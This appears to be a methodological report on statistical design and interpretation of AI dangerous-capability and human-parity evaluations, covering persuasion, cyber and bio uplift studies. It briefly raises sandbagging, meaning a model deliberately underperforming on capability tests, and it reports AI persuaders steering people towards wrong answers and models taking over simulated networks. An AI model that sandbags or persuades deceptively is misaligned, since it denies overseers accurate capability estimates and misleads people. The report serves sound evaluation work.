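To have a 90% chance of passing all five tasks, a model that truly matches experts needs about a 98% chance of passing each one. A claim about every task therefore needs a larger study, even though it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. When researchers look for danger on any of several tasks, the correction reduces false alarms but makes them much more likely to miss real dangers, unless they also enlarge the study. The FDA advises drug companies that test several outcomes or doses to plan the order of their tests in advance and to consider wider intervals, such as 97.5%.

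To claim that a model gives no material uplift on any task, a developer must show this for every task, so it should test each one against the margin without correcting for multiple comparisons. If it instead tests for significant uplift with a Bonferroni correction and accepts the claim when it finds none, each added task makes uplift on the others harder to detect. Adding tasks to the margin test makes the claim harder to establish, which is appropriate because the model could be dangerous in more ways.

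Researchers can avoid multiple tests by choosing one combined score in advance, but an average can obscure a large gain on a single task. If a model raises the success rate by 20 points on one of five tasks and has no effect on the others, the average gain is 4 points, which is below a 5-point margin. If success at one task would be enough to cause serious harm, researchers should test that task separately.

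## How many experts, tasks and attempts are needed

A model that truly matches experts can still fail a noninferiority test if the study is too small. To pass, the observed difference has to be at least 1.645 standard errors above −Δ. In one study in five, chance puts the observed difference more than 0.842 standard errors below the true difference, d. A study therefore has 80% power when

Δ + d = (1.645 + 0.842) × standard error

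If each group makes n independent attempts, and the true success rates are p_E for the experts and p_M for the model, the standard error is the square root of [p_E(1 − p_E) + p_M(1 − p_M)] / n. Solving for n gives

n = 2.487² × [p_E(1 − p_E) + p_M(1 − p_M)] / (Δ + d)²

If both rates are 54%, as in the phishing experiment, and the margin is 10 points, the part in square brackets is 0.497 and n is about 308 per group. The phishing experiment had about 25 per group.

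TOST needs a larger study because it can fail when the observed difference is too high as well as too low. If the true difference is zero, 80% power allows 10% of studies to fail on each side. That changes 0.842 to 1.282 and raises n to about 426. Because the formula divides by the square of the margin, halving the margin to 5 points multiplies both values of n by four, to about 1,229 and 1,702.

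The numbers needed also depend heavily on the true difference between the AI and the experts, which nobody knows in advance. The table holds the experts' score at 54% and the margin at 10 points.

| True difference | Noninferiority, per group | Equivalence, per group |
|---|---|---|
| Model 5 points worse | 1,233 | 1,233 |
| Model 3 points worse | 629 | 632 |
| None | 308 | 426 |
| Model 3 points better | 181 | 626 |
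| Model 5 points better | 135 | 1,213 |

Optimistic planning is risky. Researchers who expect the model to lead by 3 points and plan for 181 attempts per group have only about a 60% chance of passing if the model is equal to the experts.

For a claim of no material uplift, Δ − d replaces Δ + d, because any real uplift brings the true difference closer to the margin. If 20% of people succeed without the model and the margin is 5 percentage points, a trial needs about 792 people per group when the model doesn't change the success rate, and about 2,278 when it raises the rate by 2 points.

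A parity study can use fewer experts by running more model attempts, which are usually cheap. With unlimited model attempts, only the experts' term in the square brackets remains, and the study needs 154 expert attempts instead of 308. These attempts must be independent, which in practice means recruiting 154 different experts.

### Three sources of variation

Ten experts who attempt 31 tasks each produce 310 attempts, but those attempts contain much less information than 310 attempts by different people. If the ten happen to be unusually good, all their results are too high together. The choice of tasks can favour one side in the same way, and a model can succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next. When E experts attempt all T tasks once and the model makes R runs at each, the standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of

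A/E + B/T + C/(E × T) + D/(T × R)

A is the variance in skill between experts, and B is the variance between tasks in the model's lead over the experts. C is the variance due to luck in a single attempt by an expert, and D is the same for the model. The table uses invented but plausible standard deviations of 14.5 points for A, 30 for B, and 39 each for C and D.

| Experts | Tasks | Model runs per task | Standard error |
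|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 6.8 points |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.8 points |

Adding more tasks cannot make up for having few experts, or the reverse. With ten experts, the standard error stays above 4.6 points however many tasks they attempt, and with 100 tasks it stays above 3 points however many experts take part.

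Extra model runs help least. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a test where the model's chance of answering each question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the model's score by a third, and running it six times cuts the variance by five-ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller also advises against lowering a model's randomness setting to get steadier scores, since this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between questions.

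The number of tasks can be misleading too, because many tests contain groups of similar questions. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied a school mathematics test that makes many variants of each question by changing details in a template. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The usual correction divides the number of questions by

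1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between groups. Here ρ was about 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates were worth about 13 independent ones. Not every grouping does this much damage. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, ρ was typically only 0.034 for tasks from the same project, and 40 tasks from two projects were worth about 26 chosen at random. From the published results of ten other systems, Qiu closely predicted the typical loss of precision with two or more projects, but the loss varied widely from one system to another. Evaluators who use an established test can therefore make a first plan without a pilot study, then check it against their own results.

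If a claim covers only the exact tasks in the test, the variance between tasks does not add to its uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes this point but adds that most evaluators care about the underlying ability. A developer's threshold for cyber-attack, for example, refers to attacks in general rather than to 40 particular exercises.

Graders, prompts and software settings also add variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends measuring their effects. An AI grader may favour one system over another, and according to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), only more graders, not more questions, can reduce that error.

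### From ten experts to 56

Suppose ten experts attempt the same 100 tasks and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of their average is 15/√10, or 4.7 points. With only ten scores, the 90% interval uses a multiplier of 1.833 from the t distribution instead of the normal distribution's 1.645, so it extends about 9 points either way. Even if researchers know the model's score exactly, a model that matches these experts' average fails a test with a 5-point margin.

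For 80% power, the number of experts has to be about

(2.487 × 15 / 5)² ≈ 56

This calculation assumes that the model and the average expert are truly equal and that the test is one-sided at the 5% level. It also assumes that the experts are a random sample of the people the claim is about, that the claim covers only these tasks, and that the model has made enough runs for its own error to be negligible. Using the t distribution adds one or two experts. If the model is really 2 points worse, the number of experts needed rises to about 155. If the claim extends to other tasks of the same kind, the values in the previous table imply that 100 tasks are too few, however many experts take part, but that about 110 experts and 500 tasks would be enough.

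The 15-point standard deviation is uncertain. If it comes from a pilot study with ten experts, the 90% interval for the true value runs from about 11 to 25 points, so the main study might need between 30 and 151 experts. A cautious planner would use a standard deviation towards the upper end of that interval.

*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) presents software for planning radiology studies in a similar way. In its example, several radiologists read the same heart scans in two formats, and the study needs 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05 in accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Six radiologists would need to read 170 scans each, and five would need to read 213. With three, even 2,000 scans would not be enough. Six can be enough because each radiologist uses both formats, so most of the difference in skill between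 people cancels out. This doesn't happen when a model is compared with human experts. It would happen in an uplift study where each participant did some tasks with the model and some without, although what they learned from the model could carry over to the tasks they did without it.

Analysts often ignore this and count every answer as independent. A commentary on a veterinary study, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, describes how researchers compared AI with 11 radiologists on 50 cases and analysed more than 16,000 individual findings as if they were unrelated. This probably made their results look more significant than they were. The problem seems to be common in AI research. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluations of language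 models are 40 to 60% too small.

### Small samples

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small tests with known success rates to measure how unreliable the usual formulas are in small samples. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Intervals from the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the data, were also too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval for a single success rate, or a simple Bayesian one. Miller had recommended the standard formula for tests with many questions, so their recommendations conflict less than the two papers' titles suggest.

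Uncertainty is harder to estimate when data are clustered. Miller's correction for related questions works well with many groups, but in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations its intervals were too narrow with few. Qiu found the same problem with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and never when all the tasks came from one software project, because a single project contains no information about how projects differ. Similarly, two or three experts provide too little information about how experts differ, and no formula can correct for that.

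### When only a dozen experts exist

For some tasks, only a dozen qualified people may exist or agree to take part. If their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a study of 12 experts reaches 80% power only with a margin of about 12 points or more. Choosing a margin that wide just because the study can pass it would defeat the margin's purpose.

Evaluators can limit the claim to the experts they tested. Hillis and Schartz advise having at least four radiologists for any wider claim, and recommend limiting the claim when a study has fewer. With 12 experts and 100 tasks each, the 90% interval for the experts' average would shrink from about 8 points either way to about 2, because the only remaining uncertainty would come from luck on individual tasks. If those 12 are the only experts in the world, a claim about them is the claim the evaluators wanted to make. If they are a random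 12 out of 30, the standard error for a claim about all 30 is multiplied by √(1 − 12/30), or 0.77, which shrinks the interval from about 8 points either way to about 6.

Evaluators can also count how many of the experts the model beats, as SecureBio did with virologists. If a model clearly beats all 12 experts in a random sample, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on the share of such experts it beats is 78%. If it beats nine of the 12, the limit is 47%, so it may beat fewer than half. Counting doesn't measure the size of the model's lead, but it requires no assumption about how experts' scores vary.

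Developers could also share a baseline. If five companies each test 12 experts on their own tasks, each company gets an imprecise estimate. Pooling those 60 experts on one common set of tasks would be enough for the 5-point margin above.

### Claiming that a capability is absent

Sometimes the claim is that a model can't do a task at all, and the evidence is a series of failures. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

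1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If all 10 attempts at a task fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If all 30 attempts fail, it could still be nearly 10%. Ruling out a success rate of 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 attempts with no successes, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

A developer that plans for exactly 299 attempts can't make the claim if the model succeeds even once. If the model's true success rate is 0.1%, well below the limit, there is still a 26% chance of that happening. A plan that allows one success needs 473 attempts but raises the chance of passing from 74% to 92%.

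*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats the claim that a dangerous capability is absent as a one-sided test, with the null hypothesis that the success rate is at or above a safety threshold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests and power curves and apply them to published evaluations. They find that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability had too few trials for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

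They also propose a sequential test, which lets evaluators stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the threshold is a 1% success rate and the developer hopes to show that the model's rate is nearer 0.1%. After each attempt, evaluators divide the probability of the results so far if the rate is 0.1% by their probability if it is 1%. A failure multiplies this ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and a success divides it by ten. If the ratio reaches 20, evaluators declare the capability absent at the 1% level. A model with a true rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the ratio falls to 0.2, they stop without declaring the capability absent.

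With these limits, if every attempt fails, the test ends after 332 attempts and concludes that the capability is absent, compared with 473 attempts in the fixed plan that allows one success. A success in the first 77 attempts ends the test with the opposite conclusion. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is truly absent. These savings matter most when each attempt takes a human team several days.

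Evaluators have to choose the stopping rule in advance. Suppose they plan 299 attempts, see one success, and then continue to 473 in the hope of seeing no more. If the true success rate is 1%, this extension raises the chance of wrongly clearing the model from 5% to about 7.6%.

Other adaptive methods choose which tasks get more attempts. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gave more attempts to the tasks with the most uncertain results and needed 43 to 44% fewer attempts on tests of AI agents. This helped little on a test where the model refused nearly every harmful request, which is the usual situation when a developer claims that a capability is absent.

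If a developer makes a separate claim about each capability, each claim requires more attempts as the number of capabilities grows. For ten claims at the 1% threshold, a Bonferroni correction raises the requirement for each capability from 299 failures to 528.

### The limits of a clean result

Even a large test proves little about very rare harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test that finds no harmful responses should shift the odds between a given rate of such responses and half that rate. With 520 prompts, the size of a well-known test called AdvBench, this result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14 if the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, but by only 1.3 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would give no harmful responses in 59% of such tests.

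Kaur then asks what happens if nobody can afford more than 100,000 independent trials. For any rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result can't double the odds that the true rate is half as high. Comparing each rate with zero instead of with half of it would halve this boundary. But either way, developers that worry about harms this rare have to rely on other evidence, such as whether their safeguards would work if the model did have the capability.

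More skilful testing can provide evidence that more prompts can't. Suppose a team of experts would elicit the harmful behaviour from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of nine, about as much as from 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. But the effort counts as one trial, even if the team tried hundreds of prompts, because each prompt depended on the results of the last. A second trial requires a new team that starts from scratch. Researchers also have to check the 90% figure by giving the team a model known to have the capability. This check establishes assay sensitivity, as the novice group does in a parity study.

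A limit on a model's chance of success in one attempt also does not hold for many attempts. A model with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the risk over many attempts depends on whether the model keeps its progress after a failure. It reanalyses a 2024 evaluation in which Phuong and colleagues divided a task into four milestones and started two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models ten times from each. Both models failed every time. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, these results give 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts at individual milestones. If the model keeps its progress, they give the same confidence for only up to ten attempts.

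### Failures with a common cause

All of these calculations assume that, for a given true success rate, failing one attempt doesn't make failing the next more likely. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that their limits don't hold if attempts share a hidden cause. A model with an 8.8% chance of passing each of four milestones will pass all four about six times in 100,000 if the results are independent, but 8.8% of the time if a single hidden factor decides whether it passes all of them or none.

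Weak prompting can make every attempt fail for the same reason. Suppose a developer gives a model the same poor instructions 299 times and it fails every time. The developer can be 95% confident that the success rate under those instructions is below 1%, but has learned little about what a skilled user could achieve. If those instructions never work for any model, the failures don't change the odds that better ones would. A 10% chance beforehand that better instructions would let the model succeed half the time is still 10% afterward. Varying the instructions, tools and time limits would provide more evidence than another thousand runs of the same setup.

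For this reason, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes test results as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what follows when developers treat the lower bound as an estimate. In the simplest version, the chance of detecting that a model has crossed a danger threshold is

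1 − e^(−r × distance past the threshold)

where r is the sensitivity of the tests. Insensitive tests make every model look less dangerous than it is, and they are most likely to miss a model that has only just crossed the threshold.

When a developer argues that its model lacks a capability, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks it to explain why its tests were good enough, as well as list the model's failures. For example, the developer could show that the evaluators got the best performance they could from the model and that it was not deliberately underperforming. AISI also says that confidence in the argument should fall as results approach the threshold. A model that regularly fails at the last step of a task may need only a small improvement to succeed, while better prompting is much less likely to close the gap for one that never gets past the first step.

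## Judging claims that a model equals human experts

Researchers who compare AI with people seldom set an equivalence margin in advance. Readers can still use the number of people and tasks, the scores, and the uncertainty interval for the difference to judge what wording the data support. Persuasion experiments are a good place to start because they are large and researchers have repeated them as models improved.

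### Persuasion from 2024 to 2025

Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (April 2024) reported that arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then its best model, "don't statistically differ in their persuasiveness" from arguments written by people. The test covered 56 claims about issues such as online content moderation. For each claim, three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words, and the model wrote four, each from a different prompt. Three people read each argument and rated their agreement with the claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading. The human arguments scored highest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus's was not statistically significant.

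Anthropic set no margin and charted standard errors instead of giving an interval for the difference. Readers gave about 504 ratings of human arguments and 672 of the model's. If the ratings were independent and the changes in agreement had a standard deviation of 1 point, the 90% interval would extend about 0.1 points either way. That standard deviation is plausible because most people moved by one point or not at all. This uncertainty would be minor if a human argument typically moved readers by a full point, but not if it moved them by 0.3 points. Anthropic also corrected for multiple comparisons, which made similarity easier to claim.

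Anthropic pointed out that the human writers were not experts in persuasion, so the data provide no evidence about how the model compares with experts. Anthropic also averaged the model's results over all four prompts, although the prompt that let the model invent facts worked best, and a propagandist would presumably choose that one. The data support saying that Claude 3 Opus wrote about as persuasively as ordinary people who could earn a bonus, though Anthropic did not quantify how large a difference there might be.

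Experiments in 2025 gave mixed results. In the newsletter *Import AI 414*, Clark (2025) described a study of 1,242 people in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than humans at steering quiz-takers towards both right and wrong answers. The researchers later found that the AI's lead depended on the model and on whether the persuader was arguing for the truth, and that it faded over repeated conversations. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), participants debated either a human or GPT-4, and some of these opponents received personal information about the participants they debated.

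*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Many of the comparisons were too small to show parity on their own. The two from the GPT-4 debates had 300 participants each, which gives a 90% interval of about 0.19 standard deviations either way. The pooled difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. This interval would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.1, although Hölbling and colleagues did not set a margin. They concluded that language models "can match human performance in persuasion".

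The average gap can be near zero even if AI does better than people in some comparisons and worse in others. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that 76% of the variation between the results of the 12 comparisons they pooled reflected real differences rather than chance. If the comparisons had roughly equal weight, the true gap varied between them with a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the gap in a new comparison could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.2 to +0.3. Format may be one reason for the variation. In an analysis that took account of model, format and topic together, the AI did about half a standard deviation better in conversations than in single messages, though Hölbling and colleagues warn that 12 results are too few for such an analysis to be reliable. The pooled data support a claim about the average of these comparisons, which used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but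 not a claim that any particular model matches any particular group of people.

### A comparison that passes

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against much stronger opponents. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured each group's effect against a neutral chat about a non-political topic.

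| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

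All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The lower end of the interval for the AI's lead over them is 3.1 points, so the AI would pass a noninferiority test with any margin.

The experiment also had assay sensitivity, since the debaters clearly outperformed random members of the public. With 56 debaters, the choice of individuals added little uncertainty. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation of true ability within a group of persuaders was only about 0.7 points, compared with 15 in the earlier example of ten experts. The ten topics are a small sample of political issues, but the AI led the human persuaders on every one, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

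A model that beats the average debater could still lose to the best one. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader, and the highest, 9.9 points, was 4 points below the AI's. Their method pulls extreme scores towards the group average, which could hide an outstanding individual. Without that adjustment, three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's at the 5% level, but chance alone would produce about 16 if everyone were exactly as persuasive as the AI. The data therefore support the strong claim that these models are more persuasive than elite debaters in text conversations with strangers about policy.

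### A tie that nearly passes

Hackenburg and colleagues also limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after about 90 seconds, to match the debaters' pace. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.6, p = 0.96), which they describe as a tie. The p-value can't establish a tie, but the interval is narrow, and the 90% interval runs from about −1.4 to +1.3.

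What the claim lacks is a margin set in advance. The method from the earlier section on margins gives different answers depending on what takes the place of the placebo:

| Experts compared with | Lower end of their lead | Share to be kept | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat | 7.7 points | Half | 3.9 points | Matches experts |
| Neutral chat | 7.7 points | 80% | 1.5 points | Matches experts, narrowly |
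| Random members of the public | About 2.5 points | Half | About 1.3 points | Inconclusive, narrowly |

The last row is the closest to the method recommended earlier, because it measures what expertise adds. But it is approximate, since it combines estimates from two experiments, and a slightly different calculation could reverse the result. Hackenburg and colleagues put the unrestricted AI's lead over the uncoached debaters at 4.6 points in one analysis and 6.0 in another. The AI is better in both analyses, but a difference of 1.4 points could change the result of a test with a margin of 1.3.

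The strongest claim the results support is that the slowed-down AI came within about 1.5 points of coached debaters on a 100-point scale. The researchers could have soundly claimed that the AI "matches" the debaters if they had registered a 1.5-point margin beforehand and explained why a smaller shortfall would not matter.

They were less careful about the effect of coaching, writing that it "did not significantly improve human persuasiveness". They estimated a gain of 1.0 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +2.5. A gain of 2.5 points would be more than half of the AI's remaining lead, so this result is inconclusive.

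### From winning the test to real persuasion

Once a model clearly beats the experts, evidence about whether the test represents the real capability is more useful than a more precise estimate of the model's lead. The tie provides some of that evidence, because it suggests that the AI's advantage came mostly from speed and volume. Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. That advantage should carry over to chat apps but may be much smaller in speech, where people can take in only so many words a minute.

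Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behaviour. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). Measuring donations is closer to real fundraising than using a rating scale, although canvassers presumably do most of their work by talking rather than typing.

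When the researchers contacted participants in the attitude experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's lead over human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points (interval 0.5 to 2.4). The difference in donations after about four and a half months was inconclusive, at 1.4 pence (−2.2 to +5.0). All the participants had also agreed to take part in a study and typically talked for 10 to 14 minutes, but a political campaign would first have to persuade people to start the conversation.

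### Ten professionals on one network

Comparisons in cyber-attack involve far fewer people. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. They counted up to ten hours of work. They gave the same task to several AI agents, including two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS, which coordinates many copies of language models. They scored each valid finding on its severity and technical difficulty.

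The professionals scored between 25 and 111, with an average of 61 and a standard deviation of 28. From these scores we can calculate the intervals that Lin and colleagues did not report:

| | Better version of ARTEMIS | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 95 | 53 |
| Professionals beaten | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Difference from the average professional | +34 | −8 |
| 90% interval if every run would score the same | +18 to +50 | −24 to +8 |
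| 90% interval if runs vary as much as professionals do | −21 to +89 | −63 to +47 |
| Lower 95% limit on the share of such professionals it beats | 61% | 22% |

Each version ran only once, so nobody knows how much its score would vary between runs. If it would hardly vary, the better version clearly beats the average professional. If it would vary as much as professionals' scores do, the comparison is inconclusive. A few more runs would have settled this for much less than recruiting more professionals, since the better version's 16-hour run cost $944.

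Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for adequately powered hypothesis tests, yet they describe the technical sophistication and report quality of their agent, ARTEMIS, as "comparable to the strongest participants". The top professional scored 16 points more than ARTEMIS, and without an equivalence margin or a group of novices, there is no basis for calling that gap small. The ranking also depends on the scoring system. The better version of ARTEMIS came second on severity but third on technical difficulty, and the formula deducts nothing for false reports, which made up two of that version's 11 submissions. ARTEMIS may also have had an advantage because the researchers had refined it after studying how one of the ten professionals worked on the same network.

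The data support Lin and colleagues' statement elsewhere that their agent outscored nine of ten professionals, though only in one run on one network. The agent's other version scored 8 points below the average professional, a difference that is not significant even if its score is treated as exact. An evaluator could have taken this as support for the weaker claim of parity, but the data are also compatible with a shortfall of 24 points, or 40% of the professionals' average.

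### Expert times and "expert-level" tasks

The models in that study date from 2025, and newer ones are much stronger. But many recent cyber evaluations use people to measure the difficulty of tasks rather than to compete with the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It had only a few human timings for the six longest tasks, which take eight hours or more.

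Claude Mythos Preview solved all six tasks on every attempt. If those tasks were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% lower limit on the share it could solve would be 61%. Repeating the same six tasks would not raise that limit. The result is strong evidence that the model can do work that takes an expert about a day. It does not establish parity with experts, because AISI's measure does not show how often they would succeed at the same tasks under the same limits. AISI also restricted how much text the models could process, which it says understates what they can do.

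"Expert-level" often describes the task rather than a comparison with human experts. AISI reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its expert-level hacking challenges, which does not mean that the model has 73% of an expert's skill or beats 73% of experts. Such labels can also be poor predictors of which tasks a model will fail. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, OpenAI's model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

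Hacking competitions can supply many more people for a human baseline, and those people work under real competitive pressure. According to The Decoder, Palisade Research entered AI agents in contests against human teams. In one, the agents had a 50% chance of solving tasks that took the top 1% of teams about 1.3 hours. However, this result compares the agents with teams that did well in that contest, and the solution times exclude everyone who gave up.

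Another large human sample comes from RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a trial with 157 participants. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later gave the trial's challenges to Claude models working as agents. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, including some that participants using AI chatbots had almost never solved in eight hours. Because the participants were novices and technically skilled users, some with a security background, the results show that the agents beat non-specialists but not how they compare with professionals.

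### When the threshold doesn't mention people

The latest results are so high that a human baseline may no longer be the most useful addition. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how the two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs, so the 95% lower limit on its success rate is 78% for that network with the model's safeguards turned off. AISI compares this with GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, rather than with people. Probably few professionals working alone could do as well, but this is a judgement and not a measured result.

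OpenAI defines its Critical level for cyber-attack by what a model can do, such as carrying out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal, so it does not need a human comparison to decide whether a model has reached that level. A developer can test for this without recruiting experts or choosing how far below them a model may score and still count as equal. But the developer still has to choose targets, and 12 runs on one network provide evidence only about that network.

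The networks also have to resemble real ones. AISI notes that an earlier set of its simulations lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with people defending the system, but acknowledge that these are more expensive and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. Adding defenders would bring back a human baseline in another form, because evaluators would have to say how skilled the defenders were.

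### Expert comparisons in system cards

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a system card. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores on the Virology Capabilities Test of 57.4% for the model and 22.1% for experts. The expert score is SecureBio's original baseline, so no new virologists were tested for the comparison. The model's lead is too large for sampling error to explain, so the remaining doubts are the earlier ones about the test and its answer key.

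AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar lead across open-ended biology and chemistry questions. Models first reached its expert baseline in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60%, so claiming parity would understate these results.

Other comparisons in the Mythos Preview card are harder to interpret. On one protein task, the model's average score reportedly exceeded the 75th percentile of leading American specialists in machine learning and biology, and nearly matched the best of them. That percentile is imprecise if few specialists were tested. With 20, for example, the person at the 75th percentile of the sample could plausibly be anywhere from the 59th to the 91st percentile of the profession. The claim that the model nearly matched the best specialists also needs a margin defining how close a score must be to count.

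In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5, working alone with protein-design tools, "matches or beats skilled human operators". This was one example from the company's own experts, and it supports only the conclusion that the model did at least as well as the operators in that example. To support a general claim, Anthropic would need to report how many operators took part, how many proteins they designed and how large a shortfall counted as a match.

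In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model "falls short" of replacing the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. A high score on the virology test doesn't contradict that judgement, since the threshold concerns a few exceptional people rather than ordinary specialists. But so few of these experts exist that Anthropic would struggle to measure how far the model falls short. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, so its release decision did not depend on the judgement alone.

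## Judging uplift studies based on written plans

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps them, so in many uplift studies they have asked volunteers to write a plan and had specialists grade it. These studies don't cover laboratory work, which researchers test separately in hands-on trials, but they are much cheaper to run. Developers have used studies of written plans to help decide which safeguards a model needs. Most of these studies are small, so readers have to work out how large an uplift is still consistent with the data.

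### Twelve teams and a p-value of 0.64

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at RAND in which teams of three played attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to plan a biological attack in one of four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two language models from summer 2023. Eight specialists judged whether each plan was biologically and operationally feasible, and the researchers combined these judgements into a viability score from 1 to 9.

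The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, a difference of −0.22 with p = 0.64. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack "currently lies beyond their capability frontier as assistive tools". According to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, they also concluded that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" by non-state actors. Walsh thought this might overstate the results of a study that tested only planning.

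The p-value comes from 12 teams, four without a model and eight with one, though the study is often described as having 15. Their published scores give a 90% interval of −1.1 to +0.6 points for the uplift, which is better evidence against a large average uplift than the p-value suggests. If the margin had been 0.8 points, or 10% of the scale's range, the trial would have shown no material uplift. With the 95% interval that drug regulators prefer, the upper end rises to 0.8 and the result becomes inconclusive. But nobody set a margin in advance, and an interval based on so few teams depends heavily on the assumption that their scores are roughly normally distributed.

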